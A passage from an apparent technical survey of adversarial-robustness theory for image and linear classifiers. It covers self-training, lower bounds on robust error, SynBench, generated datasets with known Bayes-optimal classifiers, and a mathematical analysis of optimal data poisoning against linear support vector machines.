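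Their alternative, called self-training, builds a classifier from the n₀ labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs, and averages those inputs after multiplying each by its guessed label. Each input contributes θ to the average if its guessed label is right and −θ if it is wrong. If more than half the guesses are right, the errors shorten the average without changing its direction, and the noise shrinks as more inputs are added. In the proof, it is enough for about 58% of the guesses to be correct.

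The self-training guarantee requires n₀ × 288ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled inputs, which is 72 times the number of labelled examples in the other guarantee. As d grows, this factor stays at 72 and the number of labels stays at n₀. If only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, self-training needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. An ordinary network predicted their labels, and a second network trained on these images and CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in a network's predictions under attack. At ε = 8/255 per pixel value, the second network classified 62.5% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 55.4% for the earlier TRADES model without the extra images. Clean accuracy rose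 from 84.9% to 89.7%. The extra images alone did not make a network robust, since self-training without the adversarial part reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

The SVHN experiment tests more directly whether labels matter, because Carmon and colleagues had the true labels and could remove them. With 73,000 labelled images, robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written at the same time, reached a similar conclusion in a simple statistical model and on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

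The CIFAR-10 result still depended on finding suitable images. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognize CIFAR-10 images to select them from a collection that already contained very similar ones. Returns also diminished, with 100,000 extra images giving roughly half the gain of 500,000.

Stronger attacks have since lowered the 62.5% figure. The same model scores 59.53% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms of the documentation for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. An undated copy of the ranking in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query* lists the model 32nd. Some of the other models listed there were trained on 10 million or 100 million artificial images.

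By 2026 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was at least 71.1%, achieved by a large network from Peng and colleagues in 2023. The actual record may be higher, because CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, the source of this figure, lists only three results. Most models trained to resist attacks score well below 71.1%. Those in *VanillaBench* (2026) have robust accuracies of 27% to 64% and clean accuracies of 82% to 94%, compared with a clean accuracy of 99.44% for a model trained without regard to attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a small network trained with a fast method reached 50.45%, slightly more than the best previously published fast method.

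### The lowest possible robust error

More data can only bring a classifier closer to the lowest possible robust error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate this minimum for any two classes of equal size. If the attacker can turn a positive and a negative input into the same point, every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. When distance is measured by a norm, the attacker can do this if the inputs are at most 2ε apart.

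The calculation pairs as many such inputs as possible, using each input only once. With 100 inputs in each class and 40 pairs, any classifier under attack misclassifies at least 40 of the 200 inputs, or 20%. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, where the goal is to move one distribution onto another at the lowest average cost. Here a move costs 0 if the attacker can make the two points coincide and 1 if not. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the lowest robust error of any classifier is exactly (1 − C)/2, where C is the minimum average cost. In the example, C is 0.6.

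For two Gaussian classes, the best pairing comes from shifting the classes towards each other. When the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the shift reduces the absolute value of each coordinate of θ by ε, or to zero if it was smaller than ε. If the resulting vector has ℓ2 length r, the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/σ). The one-dimensional example relied on the fact that a linear classifier achieves this error.

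The formula also shows when robustness reduces clean accuracy. Suppose σ = 3 and θ has 10,000 weak coordinates of 0.05 and 100 strong ones of 0.5. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can erase the weak coordinates, so the most robust classifier gives them zero weight.

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (uses all coordinates) | 0.9% | 59% |
| Best with an attacker (uses the strong ones only) | 4.8% | 9.1% |

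The weak coordinates help ordinary classification but hurt it under attack. More data would fix the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues studied, but no amount removes this conflict. The conflict disappears, and one classifier is best for every ε, when the attacker's limit has the same shape as the noise, for example when the noise is equal in all directions and the limit is an ℓ2 distance.

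Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the lowest expected error that any learning method can achieve with a given number of training examples when θ is random. This closed the log d gap between Schmidt and colleagues' upper and lower bounds.

The pairing works on any collection of points, so they also applied it to real images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and compared the bound with the robust error of adversarially trained networks under ℓ2 attacks. The networks' error was higher than the bound, and the gap grew with ε, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped working on CIFAR-10 above ε = 1.5, even though the bound allowed a much lower error.

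This does not prove that a better network could have been trained. The bound applies only to those 4,000 images, and a larger sample would contain more close pairs. The lowest possible error on a sample is, on average, below the lowest possible error on the distribution it comes from, so part of the difference may be due to the small sample. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extended the approach with explicit bounds that use the geometry of each class in high dimensions.

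### Exact results for adversarial training

The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues do not specify their constants, so they give how fast the need for data grows but not the error of a particular classifier. More recent work derives formulas for that error in the limit where the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together in a fixed ratio. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) does this for ordinary and adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs. It focuses on "consistent" attacks, which change the prediction but not the true label.

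*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) describes exactly how adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks proceeds on two Gaussian classes whose noise may differ between directions. The training uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps.

The conflict between clean and robust accuracy reappears in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). These transformers receive labelled examples in their input and classify a new point without changing their weights. Except in a special case, adversarial training leaves their clean error a fixed amount above the minimum, even with unlimited data. The two-class model is also used to study poisoning, including backdoors in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026). A later section covers the worst possible poisoning of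 a linear classifier.

### SynBench: Gaussian data as a test for pretrained models

All of these studies use Gaussian data to study learning. *SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) instead uses Gaussian data to grade pretrained networks. Many developers take a large pretrained network, which turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation, and train only a small linear classifier on top. They want to know how good the representations are before choosing a task. The best classifier for Gaussian data is known, so any loss of accuracy or robustness after the data pass through the network must come from the network.

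The test works as follows.

1. Generate two Gaussian classes with σ = 1 and class means at a distance s on either side of the centre. Repeat this for values of s from 0.1 to 5, for which the best possible accuracy Φ(s) runs from about 54% to almost 100%.
2. Feed the points to the network as if they were images and collect the representations.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each class of representations, with the same covariance for both, and calculate the linear classifier with the lowest robust error at a chosen ε.
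4. Record its accuracy and its average margin on the points it classifies correctly. The margin is a point's distance from the decision boundary, divided by the distance of the class mean.
5. For each accuracy threshold, average the margins over all values of s, counting a margin as zero if the accuracy is not above the threshold.

For the original data, the average margin in step 4 is 1 + φ(s)/(sΦ(s)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This margin is about 2.0 at 69% accuracy and 1.03 at 98%. Step 5 gives one curve for the original data and one for the representations. The SynBench score is the area under the second curve divided by the area under the first, both measured from a minimum accuracy up to 100%.

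Ko and colleagues tested five vision transformers, a common type of image network. They compared the scores with the accuracy of linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with corrupted images. The table shows four of the models, with a minimum accuracy of 70%. Unlike "Base, no fine-tuning", "Base" had extra training on a second set of labelled images.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Score at ε = 0 | Score at ε = 0.6 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
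|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.7 | 0.01 | 0 | 81.9% | 59.1% |
| Base, no fine-tuning | 86.6 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 89.6% | 71.4% |
| Base | 86.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 95.0% | 81.2% |
| Large | 304.3 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 98.0% | 90.3% |

At ε = 0 the score ranks Base above Large, although Large does better on both image sets. At ε = 0.6 it correctly ranks Large higher, but by a small margin.

The fifth model is a Base network that cuts images into larger patches. Ko and colleagues report its score only for a minimum accuracy of 60%, where it gets 0.02 and the ordinary Base model gets 0.45. Its score at 70% is therefore at most about 0.04, while the Base model without fine-tuning gets 0.20. Yet the larger-patch model is more accurate than the Base model without fine-tuning on both CIFAR-10 (92.2%) and CIFAR-10-C (76.6%). So at ε = 0, the score puts at least two of the ten pairs of models in the wrong order.

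The score can also guide the choice of ε for adversarial training of the linear classifier on top. Four of the models scored best at ε = 0.2, and training with that value changed the average of the two accuracies by −0.1 to +0.6 percentage points. Tiny scored best at ε = 0, which is ordinary training.

Neither comparison measures robustness to an attacker. CIFAR-10-C contains images with corruptions such as noise and blur, which aren't designed to fool a particular network. The ε in the score limits changes to the representation, not the pixels, so a network could score well and still be easy to attack if tiny pixel changes cause large changes in its representation.

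## Generated images for which the best classifier can be computed

Spheres and Gaussian clusters look nothing like photographs, but nobody can compute the best classifier for real photographs because their distribution is unknown. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) fitted a statistical model to real photographs and drew new images from it. These images look like slightly blurred faces or handwritten digits, and anyone who knows the model can compute the best classifier for them, as with the spheres.

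### From photographs to a known distribution

Their model is a mixture of factor analysers. It assumes that images of one kind, such as smiling faces, vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. A single factor analyser generates an image x as

x = μ + Az + η.

Here μ is an average image, z is a short list of standard normal draws, A is a matrix that turns those draws into changes across the whole image, and η is a little independent noise in each pixel. If z has ten entries, the images lie close to a flat ten-dimensional surface. Real images of one class lie on a more curved surface, so a mixture combines many flat pieces, called components.

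The method has four steps.

1. Split a set of photographs into two classes, for example smiling and not smiling.
2. Fit a separate mixture to each class. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, z had ten entries and there was one component for every 1,000 photographs. For the MNIST digits, z had six entries and each class had 25 components.
3. Draw new training and test images from the two mixtures.
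4. To classify an image, calculate its probability density under each mixture and choose the class with the higher density. The classes are equally likely, so this rule is Bayes-optimal.

Step 4 is practical because each component is a Gaussian with few parameters. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, each component has 6,272 parameters, while a Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance would have more than 300,000.

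Richardson and Weiss made 12 datasets of faces, for attributes such as smiling and eyeglasses, and three of digits (0 or 6, 2 or 7, 4 or 5). They then adjusted the pixel noise to make the best classifier either robust or vulnerable.

### When the best classifier is easy to fool

A two-dimensional example shows why the noise matters. Suppose the points of class 1 lie near the horizontal line at height 0 and those of class 2 near the line at height 4. Both classes have the same horizontal spread and a vertical standard deviation of 0.1. The best classifier separates the classes at height 2, so an attacker has to move a typical point vertically by 2 to change its predicted class.

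If the vertical standard deviation of class 2 is raised to 1, the best rule assigns a point to class 1 only if its height is between −0.50 and 0.42. Class 1 is so thin that its density is almost zero half a unit from its line, so class 2 is the more likely source there, even though its own line is far away. The rule's clean error is only about 0.01%, but moving a typical class 1 point by 0.42 changes the label the rule gives it. If the standard deviation of class 1 were 0.01, a move of 0.05 would be enough.

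Richardson and Weiss proved general versions of both cases. In the symmetric case, every component has the same small pixel noise and its matrix A stretches z by the same amounts. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the best rule assigns each image to the nearest surface. An image from class 1 is then almost on its own surface and at least some distance D from every surface of class 2. A change of size δ alters each of these distances by at most δ, so no change smaller than D/2 can fool the classifier. (For mixtures, the proof also assumes that the components within a class are well separated.)

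In the asymmetric case, one class has almost no variance in some direction and the other class has more. As the smaller variance goes to zero, almost every point in the lower-variance class gets arbitrarily close to the boundary.

Neither result depends on the number of pixels, so Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimension alone does not explain adversarial examples. They reject the geometric argument from the spheres, that vulnerability follows from test error, for the same reason.

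Even when the most accurate classifier is vulnerable, a slightly less accurate one can be robust. In the asymmetric example, a cut at height 1 has a clean error of about 0.07%, slightly worse than the optimum. At ε = 0.5, its robust error is about 0.3%, compared with about 50% for the most accurate rule, because the attacker can push every class 1 point out of its narrow band.

For the symmetric image datasets, Richardson and Weiss set the standard deviation of the pixel noise to 0.01 in every component. For the asymmetric ones, they added a component with a noise level of 0.5 to each class. The average ℓ2 change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.3 on the symmetric male/female dataset and 0.9 on the asymmetric one. For the digits 0 and 6, it was 3.0 on the symmetric dataset and 0.5 on the asymmetric one. On faces, a change below 1.5 is almost invisible, while a change of about 3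 makes the face look clearly different.

The theory predicts the symmetric figure well. The average distance from a male or female face to the nearest surface of the other class was 6.2, and half of that is 3.1.

### What the trained classifiers learned

Richardson and Weiss trained three kinds of classifier on the 15 symmetric datasets, for which an accurate and robust rule exists. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard type of image classifier. The other two were support vector machines (SVMs), which are trained to separate the classes with a wide margin. A linear SVM has a flat boundary. The boundary of an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can be curved, because the SVM compares each new image with stored training images and gives closer ones more influence.

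The attacker could make changes of any size. Richardson and Weiss attacked the CNN with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. They attacked the SVMs and the optimal classifier with a simpler method that takes small steps along the gradient. The table gives the average change over successful attacks for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Optimal | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
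|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The CNN had a clean accuracy of at least 98% on all 15 datasets, but on these three face datasets, fooling it took only about a quarter of the change needed to fool the optimal classifier. The gap was much smaller on the digits.

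The CNN did not improve significantly when Richardson and Weiss trained it on up to a million generated images, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its weakness. Wider and deeper networks didn't help significantly either. Adversarial training with TRADES produced a robust CNN at only one of the settings they tried, and that CNN's clean accuracy was well below the RBF SVM's.

A wide margin is not enough for robustness either. The linear SVM is also trained to maximize its margin, but it was the easiest to fool on all five datasets in the table. Richardson and Weiss attribute this to its boundary being flat when the optimal one is curved.

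Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, offer a possible reason why networks miss a robust rule. They studied classes made up of several Gaussian clusters, with all the cluster centres at right angles to one another. They proved that ordinary training leads a two-layer network to respond to an average of the cluster centres, although a network with a separate unit for each cluster would be far more robust. For example, with 10,000 dimensions, 200 clusters split evenly between two classes, and every centre 100 from the origin, any two centres are about 141 apart. A robust rule can therefore withstand changes of up to about 71, whereas a network that gives all the centres equal weight fails at about 7.

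When Li and colleagues labelled each training point with its cluster instead of just its class, the network learned the robust rule. They observed similar averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not test whether it explains the results on Richardson and Weiss's face images.

### Whether adversarial examples are avoidable

Richardson and Weiss conclude that adversarial examples are often an avoidable "bug" of current training methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) had argued that they are also a property of the data. On that view, classifiers learn to rely on patterns in the images that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse.

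The symmetric datasets seem to contain such patterns too. The linear SVM was 100% accurate on the generated smiling faces, yet a change of 0.58 was enough to fool it. But a classifier can be accurate without relying on these patterns, because the optimal classifier is just as accurate and much more robust. So both accounts could be partly right, with the data containing the fragile patterns and the training method producing a classifier that relies on them even though a better rule exists.

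The evidence that the CNNs are vulnerable is solid, since every successful attack shows that a change of that size is enough to cause a misclassification. The evidence that the RBF SVMs are robust is weaker, because a better attack might need smaller changes. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker can always succeed by replacing the image with one that the SVM puts in the other class. Yet the RBF SVMs classified between 4% and 26% of the attacked images correctly, so the attack must sometimes have got stuck. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) had found that gradient attacks have limits against RBF SVMs with certain kernel widths. Its alternative attack succeeded more often and with smaller changes.

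Other studies do support the ranking. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that an RBF SVM with a narrow kernel was both accurate and more robust than linear and polynomial SVMs. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), kernel classifiers lost accuracy more gradually than neural networks as ε grew. On some datasets they were nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks.

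The RBF SVMs also lost some accuracy. They scored 86% on the brown hair dataset, compared with 99% for the CNN and 100% for the optimal classifier, and between 92% and 96% on most of the other face datasets. The CNN's degree of fragility was therefore avoidable on these images, but the RBF SVMs did not always match the optimal classifier in accuracy or robustness.

Whether the conclusion extends to real photographs depends on the fitted model. Richardson and Weiss made the pixel noise equal by hand, and this equality makes the optimal classifier robust. They acknowledge that real images may contain asymmetries. The generated task is also easier than the real one. The CNN was 100% accurate on generated smiling faces but 88% accurate when trained and tested on real ones.

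Two checks suggest that the generated images are still fairly realistic. CNNs trained only on generated faces were about 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than CNNs trained on real ones. The RBF SVM was also harder to fool than the CNN on real CelebA photographs and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but its clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pairs was 7% lower on average. Since nobody knows the best classifier for those photographs, it is unclear whether a robust classifier has to be that much less accurate.

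### Low-dimensional structure and the trade-off

According to formulas in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), clean and robust accuracy conflict for two spherical Gaussian classes under ℓ2 attacks unless the classes are equally common. If only 10% of inputs are positive in the one-dimensional example with means of −2 and +2, the most accurate threshold is 0.55, but the most robust threshold at ε = 1 is 1.10.

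In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) show that this conflict can fade when the data have few underlying dimensions. In the simplest version of their model, a hidden k-dimensional input z comes from one of two round Gaussian classes. The classifier receives only x = Wz, where W is a fixed matrix that maps z to d dimensions. They study the boundary risk, the robust error minus the clean error.

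For ℓ2 attacks, their proof limits the boundary risk of the Bayes-optimal classifier to at most

ε / (√(2π) · s),

where s is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction of the hidden space. Moving x by ε moves the hidden input by at most ε/s, so the attacker can only change the labels of points within that distance of the boundary. The standard normal density is never higher than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, which limits how many points can be that close.

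If each row of W has length 1 and W stretches all directions equally, s is √(d/k). With d = 10,000 and ε = 1, the boundary risk is then at most 40 percentage points for k = 10,000, 4 for k = 100 and 0.4 for k = 1. No classifier can have a robust error below the Bayes error, so a Bayes-optimal classifier with a small boundary risk also has close to the lowest possible robust error.

Part of this improvement comes from the scaling. In this example, reducing k moves the classes further apart in the d-dimensional space while ε stays the same, so the attacker becomes weaker relative to the data. Low-dimensional structure also doesn't protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the boundary risk of a rule that uses only one coordinate of x stays above a fixed positive value, however large d becomes. But in the linear version of the model, adversarial training produces a classifier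 whose boundary risk goes to zero as s grows relative to ε, even though the training doesn't use W.

They also tested the idea on MNIST with mixtures of factor analysers, using 1, 10 or 100 hidden dimensions. For each setting, they took one generated image of a six and increased ε until the optimal classifier mislabelled it. This happened at ε = 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively, so fewer hidden dimensions did go with greater robustness.

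These figures probably overstate the robustness, because Javanmard and Mehrabi designed the attacks against a separate neural network instead of the optimal classifier. Richardson and Weiss attacked the optimal classifier directly and needed an average change of only 2.98 for zeros and sixes with six hidden dimensions. However, their fitted models also differ in other ways.

### Datasets with a chosen Bayes error

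The optimal classifier makes almost no errors on Richardson and Weiss's images, but many real tasks have overlapping classes. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed how to generate images with almost any chosen Bayes error. They used a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns Gaussian noise into an image and can also run exactly in reverse. They trained it on real images so that each class corresponds to its own Gaussian cluster and all clusters have the same covariance.

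The flow leaves the Bayes error unchanged because it is invertible. Each image corresponds to exactly one point in the Gaussian space. The flow stretches or squeezes the space around that point, which rescales the density of every class by the same factor. The relative probabilities of the classes stay the same, so the best classifier makes the same errors on the images as on the Gaussian points.

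The Bayes error of the Gaussian clusters is much easier to calculate. With two equally likely classes, the calculation reduces to the one-dimensional example. For more than two classes, Theisen and colleagues used a numerical method that relies on the clusters' shared covariance.

A temperature τ, which multiplies the standard deviation of every cluster, controls the Bayes error. In the one-dimensional example, τ = 0.5 would lower the error from 2.3% to about 0.003%, and τ = 2 would raise it to 15.9%. The same trained flow can therefore produce easy and hard versions of a dataset.

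An invertible map can change the robust error, because it can change the distances between inputs. Dividing every input in the one-dimensional example by 10 leaves the Bayes error at 2.3% but moves the means to −0.2 and +0.2. An attacker then needs only ε = 0.2 to raise the error to 50%, instead of ε = 2. A flow therefore gives a known limit on clean accuracy but not on robust accuracy.

Theisen and colleagues trained image networks on generated versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks' error was close to the Bayes error at low temperatures, but the gap grew as the task became harder.

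Theisen and colleagues also used the flows to estimate the Bayes error of 11 real datasets, with less success. For six of them, the estimate was higher than the error an existing network had achieved. The clearest case is CIFAR-10, with an estimated minimum of 2.46% and a best reported error of 0.3%. The flow must therefore have represented the real images poorly, they suspect because it had too few training images. The Bayes error is exact for the generated images, but they know of no obvious way to tell how close it is to the Bayes error of the real ones.

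In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more detailed images with a newer type of flow. They trained a separate flow for each class and combined the densities to get the exact probability of each class for any image. The Bayes error was 0.23% for generated pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, and about 4.0% for a generated version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Five types of network trained on 50,000 of the animal pictures had error rates between 2.0% and 3.0%, so most of their errors were avoidable.

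Khorasani and colleagues tested these networks with random noise but not with adversarial attacks. The highest noise level cut accuracy from about 97% to 77%. Their generated animal pictures are smoother than photographs, with only 56% to 69% as much variation in fine texture. This matters little for recognising a cat by its shape, but it could make the pictures a poor guide to attacks that exploit fine texture.

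## The worst possible poisoning of a linear classifier

On simulated data, researchers can sometimes calculate the worst damage a poisoner can do. Suya and colleagues did this for linear classifiers to find out why the best attacks known do much more damage on the Enron emails than on handwritten sixes and nines.

Four leading attacks on linear support vector machines did about equally well on any one dataset. This suggests that the differences in damage between datasets come from the data, but all four attacks could also share a weakness. On Enron, several of them did less damage when they had more poison. An optimal attack never gets worse with more poison, so these attacks were not optimal.

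### Defining the optimal attack

The victim trains on the clean and poisoned points together and picks the classifier with the lowest average loss. Suya and colleagues define the optimal attack as the poison that gives the victim's classifier the highest error on fresh clean data. The poison must stay within the poisoning ratio ρ and the constraint set. They prove that, under standard conditions, the damage approaches the value calculated from the distribution itself as the training set grows.

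They also prove that an attacker never does worse by using the full allowance of poison than by using less, provided that poisoned points may lie anywhere clean points can. An attacker with points to spare can use them to copy the existing mix of clean and poisoned data. The victim then trains on more data in the same proportions and arrives at the same classifier.

Their data-generating model generalizes the one-dimensional example in the first section. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. The means here are −m and +m, although the theorem also covers means not centred on zero. The constraint set is the interval [−u, u], and a poisoned point can have either label.

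The classifier predicts the sign of wx + b. Suya and colleagues simplify the problem by restricting the weight w to +1 or −1, so training can only move the threshold and choose which side of it counts as positive. Training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(wx + b)), where y is the label. A point has no loss if it is on the correct side of the threshold and at least 1 away from it. Otherwise, its loss grows by 1 for every unit it moves in the wrong direction.

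### Why two points are enough

The optimal attacker needs only two kinds of poison: points at +u with a negative label and points at −u with a positive label. Every point with a positive hinge loss contributes a gradient of the same size to the threshold, however far away it is, so some mix of these two kinds can produce any threshold gradient that poison can produce. These points also have the largest loss that poison can have while the classifier points the right way, so they push training most strongly towards reversing the classifier's direction.

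The theorem has two cases. If the attacker can't make training reverse the classifier, the best attack puts all the poison at one end and shifts the threshold. For means of −m and +m, the shift s is the solution of

½Φ((s + 1 − m)/σ) − ½Φ((−s + 1 − m)/σ) = ρ,

and the error becomes

½Φ(−(m − s)/σ) + ½Φ(−(m + s)/σ).

If the attacker can make training reverse the classifier, the error becomes Φ(m/σ), which is one minus the Bayes error. This is possible when

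ρ(1 + u) ≥ f(1 + m) − f(1 − m), where f(t) = tΦ(t/σ) + σφ(t/σ)

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Here f(1 − m) is the average loss of the correct classifier on clean data, and f(1 + m) is the average loss of the reversed one.

### The example with means of −2 and +2

When σ = 1 and ρ = 3%, the threshold before the attack is at 0, and 15.9% of each class is either on the wrong side or within 1 of the threshold. These points pull the threshold equally in both directions. Negative labels at +u add a pull to the right equal to that of 3% of the clean data. The threshold moves right until the net pull of the clean points to the left balances this, at about 0.124.

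The error on the positive class rises from 2.28% to 3.03%, but the error on the negative class falls to 1.68%. The average error rises by only 0.08 percentage points, to 2.36%. The averaging learner in the first section did much worse, because an average depends on how far away each poisoned point is.

Reversing the classifier requires a much larger constraint set. On clean data, the correct classifier has an average loss of 0.083 and the reversed one has an average loss of 3.000, so reversal adds 2.917 per clean point. Each poisoned point has a loss of 1 + u under the correct classifier and zero under the reversed one. With 3 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, reversal therefore removes 0.03 × (1 + u) of poisoned loss per clean point, which exceeds 2.917 once u is above about 96. The attacker puts half the poisoned points at each end, and the error rises to 97.7%.

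The table applies the same formulas to other settings, all at ρ = 3%.

| Means | σ | Clean error | Error after the shift | Smallest u that reverses the classifier | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1 | 15.87% | 15.93% | 53 | 84.1% |
| ±2 | 1 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 96 | 97.7% |
| ±4 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.27% | 166 | 99.997% |
| ±2 | 2 | 15.87% | 15.95% | 88 | 84.1% |

Suya and colleagues conclude that well-separated classes with little spread are harder to poison. In the table, classes that are further apart do need a larger u before the classifier reverses, and they have a lower error after the shift. Separation limits the increase in error less reliably, and the largest increase, 0.26 points, occurs with means of ±4. In that case, the threshold moves by about 1.4 because few clean points lie near it to counteract the poisoning.

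### What changes when the weight is free

The weight in a real support vector machine can take any value, which helps the attacker. If half the poison is again at each end, the threshold stays at 0. When w is close to zero, nearly every clean point has a loss of 1 − w·yx, and yx averages 2. A small increase in w therefore lowers the average clean loss by 2 times the increase and raises the poison's contribution by 0.03u times the increase. Once u exceeds 2/0.03, or about 67, the best weight is negative and the classifier is reversed. With the weight fixed at ±1, reversal requires a u of 96. Suya and colleagues leave the optimal attack on a free weight to future work.

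They tested both situations on simulated data, with 10,000 training points, 10,000 test points and class means of −10 and 0. In one experiment they kept u at 20 and varied σ. The error under attack fell as the distance between the means grew relative to σ, and the best existing attack came close to the theoretical optimum. At small ratios, the existing attack did slightly more damage than their implementation of the optimal attack, which they attribute to numerical error in solving for the shift. The free weight may also have contributed, since the theorem's attack is optimal only when the weight is fixed.

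In another experiment, they put all the poison at +u with a negative label, left the weight free and increased u. Beyond a certain u, the error rose gradually instead of jumping. Training reduced the classifier's weight to limit the loss on the distant poison points. This brought the scores of the clean points closer together, so a small shift of the threshold misclassified more of them. Classes with less spread were again harder to damage.

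These results are some evidence that existing attacks are not weak. However, an attacker in one dimension has few places to put the poison, so coming close to the optimum is much easier there than on images with hundreds of pixels.

### From one dimension to many

A linear classifier reduces each input to a single number, the score w·x, however many dimensions the input has. Suya and colleagues therefore measure the data along the weight vector w of the classifier trained on clean data.

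- Projected separability (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Projected standard deviation (SD) is the spread of the scores within the classes.
- Projected constraint size (Size) is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted point can have.

Doubling all the weights would double all three measures without changing any prediction, so the paper uses the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Higher values of both should mean more robust data. In the one-dimensional example, Sep is 4, SD is 1 and Size is 2u, so Sep/SD is 4. Sep/Size is 0.2 when u = 10 and drops to 0.02 when u = 96.

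They also prove an upper limit on the damage for any data distribution. With hinge loss, the error under the optimal attack is at most

L + ρ(1 + Size),

where L is the average loss of the clean classifier on clean data. The proof takes three steps.

1. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned classifier's error is no higher than its average loss on clean data.
2. Adding its loss on the poison can only raise this figure. The poisoned classifier has the lowest total loss on the combined data, so the clean classifier's total loss must be at least as high.
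3. The clean classifier's total loss is L plus its loss on the poison, which is at most 1 + Size per poisoned point.

The limit is loose. In the one-dimensional example with u = 10, it allows an error of 71%, although the optimal attack on the fixed-weight classifier reaches only 2.36%. Above u = 15, the limit exceeds 100% and gives no information.

### How well the measures fit real data

The table shows results for support vector machines at ρ = 3%. Dogfish consists of photographs of dogs and fish, and the task in Adult is to predict income from census data. For the filtered version of Enron, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the classifier's boundary. They took the IMDB film review figure from an earlier study in which the victim filtered its data.

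| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

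The three datasets with the smallest increases have the highest values of both ratios, and the two Enron datasets have very low values of both. Clean error is a much poorer predictor of the increase. Adult has the highest clean error and one of the smallest increases, whereas filtered Enron has the lowest clean error and the largest increase.

Adult fits the pattern less neatly than the table suggests. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios only from test points that the clean classifier gets right. With all test points included, Adult's Sep/SD drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. They argue that the correctly classified points are the relevant ones because poisoning can add errors only there. That is reasonable, but Sep/SD explains Adult's robustness only with this choice of points. Sep/Size is consistent with it either way, since Adult's value is 0.18 on all test points. The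 attack raises Adult's error by 3.2 points, slightly more than the poisoning ratio, so it narrowly meets their criterion for an effective attack.

The Dogfish figure is uncertain for a different reason, which is that the attack seems to have overfitted to the test data. The attackers could see that data, and there were few images. At ρ = 3%, the poisoned classifier had an error of 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images, so the figure in the table draws on both sets.

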